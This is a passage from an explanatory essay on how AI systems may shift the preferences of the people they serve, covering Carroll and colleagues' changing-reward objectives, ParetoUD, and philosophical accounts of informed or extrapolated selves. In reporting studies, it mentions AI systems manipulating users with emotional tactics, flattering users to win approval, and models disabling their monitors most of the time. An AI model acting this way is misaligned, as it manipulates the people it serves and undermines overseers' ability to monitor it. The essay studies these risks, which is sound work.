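An ordinary system suggests pandas and changes her taste, while one that ignores gains from changing her taste suggests cats. To build the second system, designers need to know what she would have clicked on if her opinions had stayed the same, and her past clicks may already reflect earlier suggestions. They could learn this from people who have each seen only one post, but would then have much less data.

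Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with ten kinds of user and ten kinds of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and it didn't make the recommendations noticeably less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

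Armstrong and Gorman describe a subtler failure. A mobile game can match a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive, flashy sword. The player loses, concludes that the sword made the difference, and buys one. Suppose the designers stop the AI from profiting when players change their minds about which items are best, but still let it profit when they learn how the game works. Players' opinions of items tend to change as they learn the game, so an AI that chooses matches to teach them lessons it profits from can end up changing their opinions of the sword, just as if it were rewarded for doing so.

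Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. If they mark all of a woman's beliefs as delicate, the AI gains nothing by telling her that a care home is about to close. If they mark only her values, they need a way to distinguish her values from her beliefs, which Carroll and colleagues found hard.

### Separating the asker from the actor

Designers could also have one system interview the woman and record what she wants, and another book her holiday. If nobody scores the interviewer on how well the holiday goes, it gains nothing by steering her towards an answer that is easy to satisfy. Many AI systems already learn a reward function before they maximise it, so designers would only have to keep the two stages apart.

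The interviewer still needs a score of its own, and the concert robot shows how a weak one can fail. If the robot worked only at the door, it would have no reason to hand out extra wristbands. But it would still never check an ID, because a check would lower its score by 1 point, while going by looks would lower it by an average of only 1/300 of a point. A third of its wristbands would go to guests who are too young. An interviewer with no stake in the holiday might be just as careless about finding out what the woman wants.

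Scoring the interviewer on how well it predicts her later choices would make it more careful, but would also give it a reason to make her predictable. If everyone says yes to a question, the answer is easy to predict. Designers could instead compare its record with choices she made before the interview, which it could not have affected. That would work for choices about holidays, but not for a decision she has never faced, such as where her father should live.

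The separation can also break down over time. If a company retrains the interviewer whenever customers complain about their holidays, it rewards the interviewer for asking questions that lead to easy bookings, even though no designer chose that reward.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a related method in which the system's reward comes from the person's feedback on an action other than the one it took. An action that distorts her judgement therefore doesn't receive the inflated rating.

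### Learning before knowing what is allowed

An AI that has no reason to steer people may still go too far in studying them. Some writers on AI safety see a circular problem, because the AI must learn what people value before it can tell which ways of learning are acceptable. In the meantime, it might hurt people to see how they react, operate on their brains, or create and discard conscious copies of them. It might also keep building computers to refine its model of human values and never decide that it had learned enough. Designers can limit its time, its computing power and the number of people it studies, but they would need to know most of what the AI is supposed to find out to make the list of limits complete.

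One reader suggested that the AI first learn from books, films and the internet, without contacting anyone, and start talking to people only when it knows enough to avoid hurting them. The reader was about 80 percent confident that this would prevent significant harm once the AI started talking to people.

Language models make this reply much more convincing because they learn from huge amounts of text before their first conversation. A current chatbot can explain why nobody should torture a woman to find out what she wants. For basic needs such as freedom from pain, the circle no longer looks like a serious obstacle to knowing what is allowed.

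However, a model can learn a norm without following it. Training on user approval evidently did not erase what Williams and colleagues' chatbot had learned about proper advice, because it still gave proper advice to most users. Hudson's models had presumably learned from their training text that people object to a machine disabling its monitor, yet they disabled theirs most of the time when they had the chance.

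Existing text is also a weaker guide to less obvious cases. Almost every writer condemns torture, but few have considered whether an interviewer should ask a tired woman about her tiredness before or after asking about her father's care. A model trained on this text also learns how to persuade people. Learning from text first therefore seems enough for an AI to know that the worst experiments are wrong, but not how to interview one person fairly.

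### Influence without a motive

Even if one of these designs works perfectly and the AI gains nothing from any particular answer, its questions can still change the person. People named higher prices for a keyboard after seeing a higher number, although the researchers had no interest in selling them one. In Rahman and colleagues' study, models shifted people's values even though they had instructions not to argue for any value.

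A model may also have manipulative habits that don't depend on its present goal. In another *CogManip* experiment, researchers told the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to steer users towards an option, keep them talking or make them more dependent. The model turned to emotional tactics that weaken people's resistance. But the researchers also found some tendency to manipulate without such an instruction, so deleting the instruction would not remove that tendency.

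Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals instead limit how much the AI asks. Like counterfactual learning, they require designers to define "asking" in advance. If any sentence with a question mark counts, so does a leading question like "You must be longing for some peace?", and an AI could faithfully act on the answer it would have produced. If designers fix the exact wording, time of day and order of the questions, the AI cannot choose a leading question, but the designers' choices will shape the answers.

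The AI could choose the order of its questions at random. Suppose that 60 in 100 women choose a care home if the AI asks about their tiredness first, and 40 in 100 do if it asks about that last. An AI that gains when women choose care homes would always ask about tiredness first. An AI that tosses a coin favors neither order, and about 50 in 100 women will choose a care home. But for at least 20 of those 100 women, the answer depends on the order, so the coin toss determines what the AI records as their preference.

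## Which version of a changed person the AI should serve

Suppose an AI's questions have changed what a person wants, whether or not the AI had any reason to change her. In the holiday example, a leading question might have made the woman love quiet. If the AI then booked her a quiet holiday, whether it served her well depends on whether her old or new preference counts.

### A person whose reward function changes

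Most methods for training AI assume that each person has one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food, and the assistant can't obey both instructions.

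Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard way to describe a task in reinforcement learning. An ordinary process has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state" θ, which covers anything that affects how she judges things, including her beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R<sub>θ</sub>, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world:

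$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here, s is the state of the world at time t, a is the AI's action, and T gives the probability of each possible next step. Any of the reward functions can score any moment, including moments when the person is in a different cognitive state. This lets the model represent someone who, while sober, objects to what she will enjoy when drunk.

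In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy material, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, in which case he goes back to his ordinary views. His two selves score each step as follows.

| | Show the material | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his ordinary views | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the AI's score is how Bob feels at each moment, added up over time:

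$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The first piece of material costs 100, because Bob still has his ordinary views when he sees it. Every later piece earns 100.

| Steps the AI plans for | Do nothing throughout | Show the material throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

An AI that plans for three or more steps therefore converts him. The original Bob would have scored ten steps of this at −1,000.

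Defending the AI because Bob ends up happy requires adding up his feelings, which assumes that his two selves score on the same scale and can favor a plan that every version of him rejects. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person scores the AI's inaction at 5 and its influence at 0. After being influenced, he scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but over ten steps inaction totals 50, while influencing him nine times and then stopping totals 185.

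### How first preferences can lock in a mistake

An alternative is to score everything by what the person wanted at the start. If Bob has ordinary views when the AI meets him, it leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy material. If he later gives up those beliefs, the AI converts him back, because only his initial preferences count.

Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that learns his preferences at that stage and keeps serving them may encourage those ways of thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again every month may not help, since he may repeat the preferences the chatbot has been reinforcing.

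An AI that scores by a person's first preferences may still change those preferences. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, and by his present standards it should. But once he lives as a poet, he hates it. An AI that serves his original ambition keeps him writing, even though he now scores every step at −10.

### Eight ways to score the AI

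Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each would do with Bob, starting from his ordinary views, and with Derek.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Permits bad influence |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him | Permits bad influence |
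| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Permits bad influence and lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have developed without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Permits bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI doesn't alter how he develops | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Forbids nearly all action |
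| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Permits bad influence |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Permits bad influence if they choose badly |
| ParetoUD | Every version he could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often forbids all action |

The real-time objective resembles the way companies train recommendation systems on clicks. Final reward permits even more influence, because it ignores the objections Bob had along the way. An AI maximizing it would convert him even if it planned only a single step. People are often better judges of an experience afterwards, but this objective lets the AI choose which version of Bob does the judging. Carroll and colleagues think standard training from human feedback resembles the final-reward objective, since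 raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

Natural shifts reward, which is close to the path-specific objectives in the previous section, avoids some lock-in because its standard changes as the person would have changed without the AI. But Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry anyway, so the AI would still have reason to push him. Constrained real-time reward prevents this by forbidding the AI from changing how he would have developed, but a tutor or therapist under that rule could do very little.

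With myopic reward, the AI optimizes only one step ahead. This protects Bob while he has his ordinary views, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy content. Privileged reward works well if the designers pick the right version of the person, but choosing that version is the problem they were trying to solve.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a plan π only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about finds it at least as good as inaction:

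$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

EU is the total reward that version θ expects, and π<sub>noop</sub> is the plan of doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the AI must pick one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. For Bob, the only plan that passes is doing nothing.

The objective does allow some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could talk Taylor into either. The future cook and the future teacher would each prefer their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The objective permits both plans, so the AI can decide which person Taylor becomes.

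Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a cleverer formula could do better than all eight. Diana is on the sofa with her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores them at 100 and −100. Her scores are identical to Bob's, and the AI's actions change her state in the same way. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want anyone to convert Bob, yet a formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Designers could add more information about each case, such as whether the new view rests on false beliefs, but they would then have to decide which information matters.

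### Why planning less far ahead helps only in part

Converting Bob pays only from the third step, so designers might simply stop the AI from planning that far. The length of time over which an AI adds up its rewards is its planning horizon. According to Carroll and colleagues, shortening it can affect influence in three ways:

- It can put slow methods out of reach. An AI that plans for five steps can't learn a method of persuasion that takes ten.
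- It can make influence not worth the initial cost, as with Bob.
- It can hide the later costs of influence. Misleading headlines get clicks today but teach readers to distrust the site. A system that looks one step ahead uses them, and one that looks further ahead may stop.

The third effect works against the other two. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, but a system that plans further ahead might learn to make its users addicted. Influence can also be the better plan only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed case, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Its total reward is higher only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

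Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where influence is permanent, long horizons always give the AI an incentive to influence a person if the changed person can be made happier on average than the unchanged one. Short horizons are also harder to enforce than they look. A recommendation system may choose one video at a time, but if it is scored on the length of the whole viewing session and its owners keep retraining it on the results, it can come to behave as if it had planned the session.

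### Serving the present self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discusses the view that a person should act on her present aims and give no special weight to aims she will have later. An assistant built on this view would follow Alice's latest instruction. It would respect her authority over her own life, and nobody would need to judge which of her selves is wiser.

Alice has put her assistant in the position of the wife in one of Parfit's examples. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he begs her. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. If she agrees, she betrays his younger self, who trusted her.

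Old ambitions don't always deserve such loyalty, though. Parfit also imagines a man who, when young, wanted most of all to be a poet, whether or not the wish lasted, but who now has no interest in poetry. It seems absurd that he should write poems to satisfy his younger self. The difference may be that the Russian foresaw his change and regarded it as corruption, while the would-be poet merely lost interest. An AI would need to know how a person regarded the change beforehand, as well as what she wanted before and after.

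A person's present wishes may also reflect a passing mood. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that an assistant that maximises what users say they want will reinforce momentary impulses that they later reject. It also warns against the opposite error, in which an assistant tries to infer users' "true" values and reads its own arbitrary interpretation into their behaviour.

### Serving a better-informed self

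A less arbitrary way to look past someone's impulses is to ask what they would want if they knew all the facts. The philosopher Peter Railton developed an influential version of this idea in 1986. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie, thinking clearly, would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. On Railton's account, Lonnie's good depends on what this informed self would want him to want in his actual situation, rather than on what the informed self would want for himself.

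This approach is attractive for an AI because it separates mistakes about the world from differences in values. If Bob is drawn to conspiracy theories only because he believes false claims, his informed self would not be drawn to them.

David Sobel objected that nobody could have all the relevant information at once. To compare two lives properly, a person must know what each is like from the inside. But part of the experience of growing up Amish, for example, may be not knowing how other people live, and someone with vivid knowledge of every other life can't have that experience. She could try the lives one after another, but the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would still have to compare them all at the end, from a point of view that belongs to none of them.

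Connie Rosati raised a related worry, that taking in so much information would change a person's character and might produce someone whose advice the original person has no reason to accept. Suppose the woman choosing a care home learns that her fully informed self, having vividly experienced ten thousand deaths, finds her father's wish to stay at home rather trivial. She could reasonably reply that this person is no longer her.

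These objections seem strong against using full information to define what is good for someone, but weaker against more modest uses of the idea. An AI can tell Lonnie the one relevant fact, that he is dehydrated, and let him decide, without modeling a fully informed Lonnie.

### Who chooses the path of extrapolation

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a powerful AI should begin from what humanity would want if people not only knew more but also thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI should act where these wishes agree. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but the same reasoning can apply to one person. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the person's extrapolated wishes are a privileged reward that belongs to a self nobody can become.

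A person could learn more and think longer in many ways, which may lead to different conclusions. An AI could predict what the woman in the care-home example would want after a year of nursing her father and then a year of reading about the costs of care, or it could put the reading first. The order may decide her conclusion, as Sotala noted about moral dilemmas. If the AI chooses what she learns and in what order, it can steer the prediction toward wishes it finds easy to satisfy, as it could with the order of its questions. If designers choose, their idea of growth shapes the result.

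Yudkowsky answers that the extrapolation should follow people's wishes about how it should go. This gives the woman a say, but her wishes about how to grow may change as she grows. The AI must then decide whether her earlier or later wishes guide the next step, which is the original question again. Earlier influence may also have produced her present wishes about growth.

Requiring the paths to agree offers some protection. If the AI tries a hundred paths and the woman wants her father to be free of pain at the end of every one, it hardly matters which path the AI would have chosen. If 60 end with him in her house and 40 with him in a care home, the extrapolation gives no answer and the AI should leave the decision to her. This requirement leaves many of the questions people want help with unanswered, and someone must still choose the hundred paths.

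It is also hard to predict what a person will come to want, because small differences early in a life can grow into large ones. The AI's own behavior will be part of her life, so to predict what she will want after ten years with it, the AI has to assume how it will behave.

### Approval before and after

Carroll and colleagues describe a simpler test that Cass Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul have suggested, under which a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left her better off. Converting Bob passes this test, so Richard Pettigrew proposed that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Converting Bob then fails, and so does the interview that rids the woman of her sense of duty to her parents, because the thought of losing it would have horrified her beforehand. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to longer plans and to all the selves a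 person could become.

Under a test this strict, Charlie's chatbot can't change his unhealthy thinking if he approves of it now, however grateful he would be afterwards. The test also protects whatever state a person happens to be in. Once the woman has lost her sense of duty and is relieved to be rid of it, an AI would need her approval to restore it, and she would refuse. So the test can rule out causing the change, but it doesn't show how an AI should put things right afterwards. The most defensible course may be to tell her that the interview probably changed her view, give her the considerations that her earlier self would have raised, and then help with what she decides.

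The result also depends on how far apart "before" and "after" are. Each of twenty small changes might pass because the person approves of it both just before and just after, while the whole sequence fails because she ends up with views that would have appalled her at the start.

Pettigrew has also proposed deciding by a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves want. For Bob, let p be the weight on his ordinary self. Showing the material scores 100 − 200p per step, and doing nothing scores 110p − 100, so the AI does nothing only if p is above about 65 percent. Setting p at least makes the choice explicit. But the same weight would leave Diana on the sofa, so the designers need some other reason to weight her selves differently.

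### Why freezing a person is also a distortion

People often find out what they value by living and by answering other people's questions, which is a reason to let the AI change them in some ways despite these difficulties. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, teach a person things she couldn't have learned otherwise and change what she cares about. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who deliberately try to acquire a value they only half understand, such as a student who takes a class to learn to love classical music. An AI that served only the student's present taste would recommend that she drop the class.

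Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, turn this concern into a mathematical model. A person has values V, her assistant has a record M of those values, and E stands for the values that work best in her society at the time:

$$\dot{V} = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot{M} = \lambda(V - M)$$

In the first equation, the assistant pulls her towards its record with strength α, while experience pulls her towards E with strength w. In the second, the record catches up with her at rate λ. If society changes at a steady speed, she ends up (α + λ) ÷ (λw) steps behind it. With the model's default settings (0.1 for α and λ, 0.05 for w), she is 40 steps behind. Removing the assistant's pull reduces the lag to 20 steps, while keeping the pull but updating the record five times as fast reduces it to 24.

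In simulations with a sudden, extreme change in society, people whose assistant had a strong pull on them stayed stuck with outdated values and kept using the assistant because it still agreed with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

The simulations contain no real people, and the lag follows from the assumption that an assistant pulls its user towards her past. In the model, success also means fitting in with society, so someone who resists a cruel new norm counts as failing to adapt. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such resistance may be a moral necessity and say they make no ethical prescription. They propose that the assistant weaken its pull when its user's values are far from E. The assistant would then have to know E, so it would need its own view of which values suit the times.

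Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply to Carroll and colleagues more directly. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. They suggest that an AI should improve a person's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change her. One limit restricts conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another restricts how much she would regret the whole course of events when she looks back at the end.

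These limits would let a tutor or therapist work, which is an advantage over ParetoUD. But neither would protect Bob. A committed conspiracy theorist may have no inner conflict and no regrets, and the second limit relies on the judgment of the self that the AI has shaped. Kanwal and Tran also want changes to be well grounded in knowledge and bounded against manipulation. Bob's protection would depend entirely on those requirements, which bring back the problem of defining manipulation.

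### Whether she has changed at all

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows each version of the person and how one turns into another. A real assistant sees only that the person gave one answer last week and a different one today. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people's answers change when no AI is trying to influence them. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and six of the cases appeared in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

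On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. They were less consistent when each patient had several points in their favour. As with the snack ratings, this could be noise rather than a change of mind. But some participants seemed to change how they decided, for example by considering fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have done so because they saw more clearly what mattered or because they wanted to finish sooner.

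Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness or inattention. They add that an AI can't tell the two apart from choices alone. It therefore has to learn the reason for a change, usually by asking. If Alice wants fast food because her doctor has told her the diet is no longer necessary, her old instruction has lost its purpose. If she wants it because she has had a long day, she probably gave the instruction for days like that.
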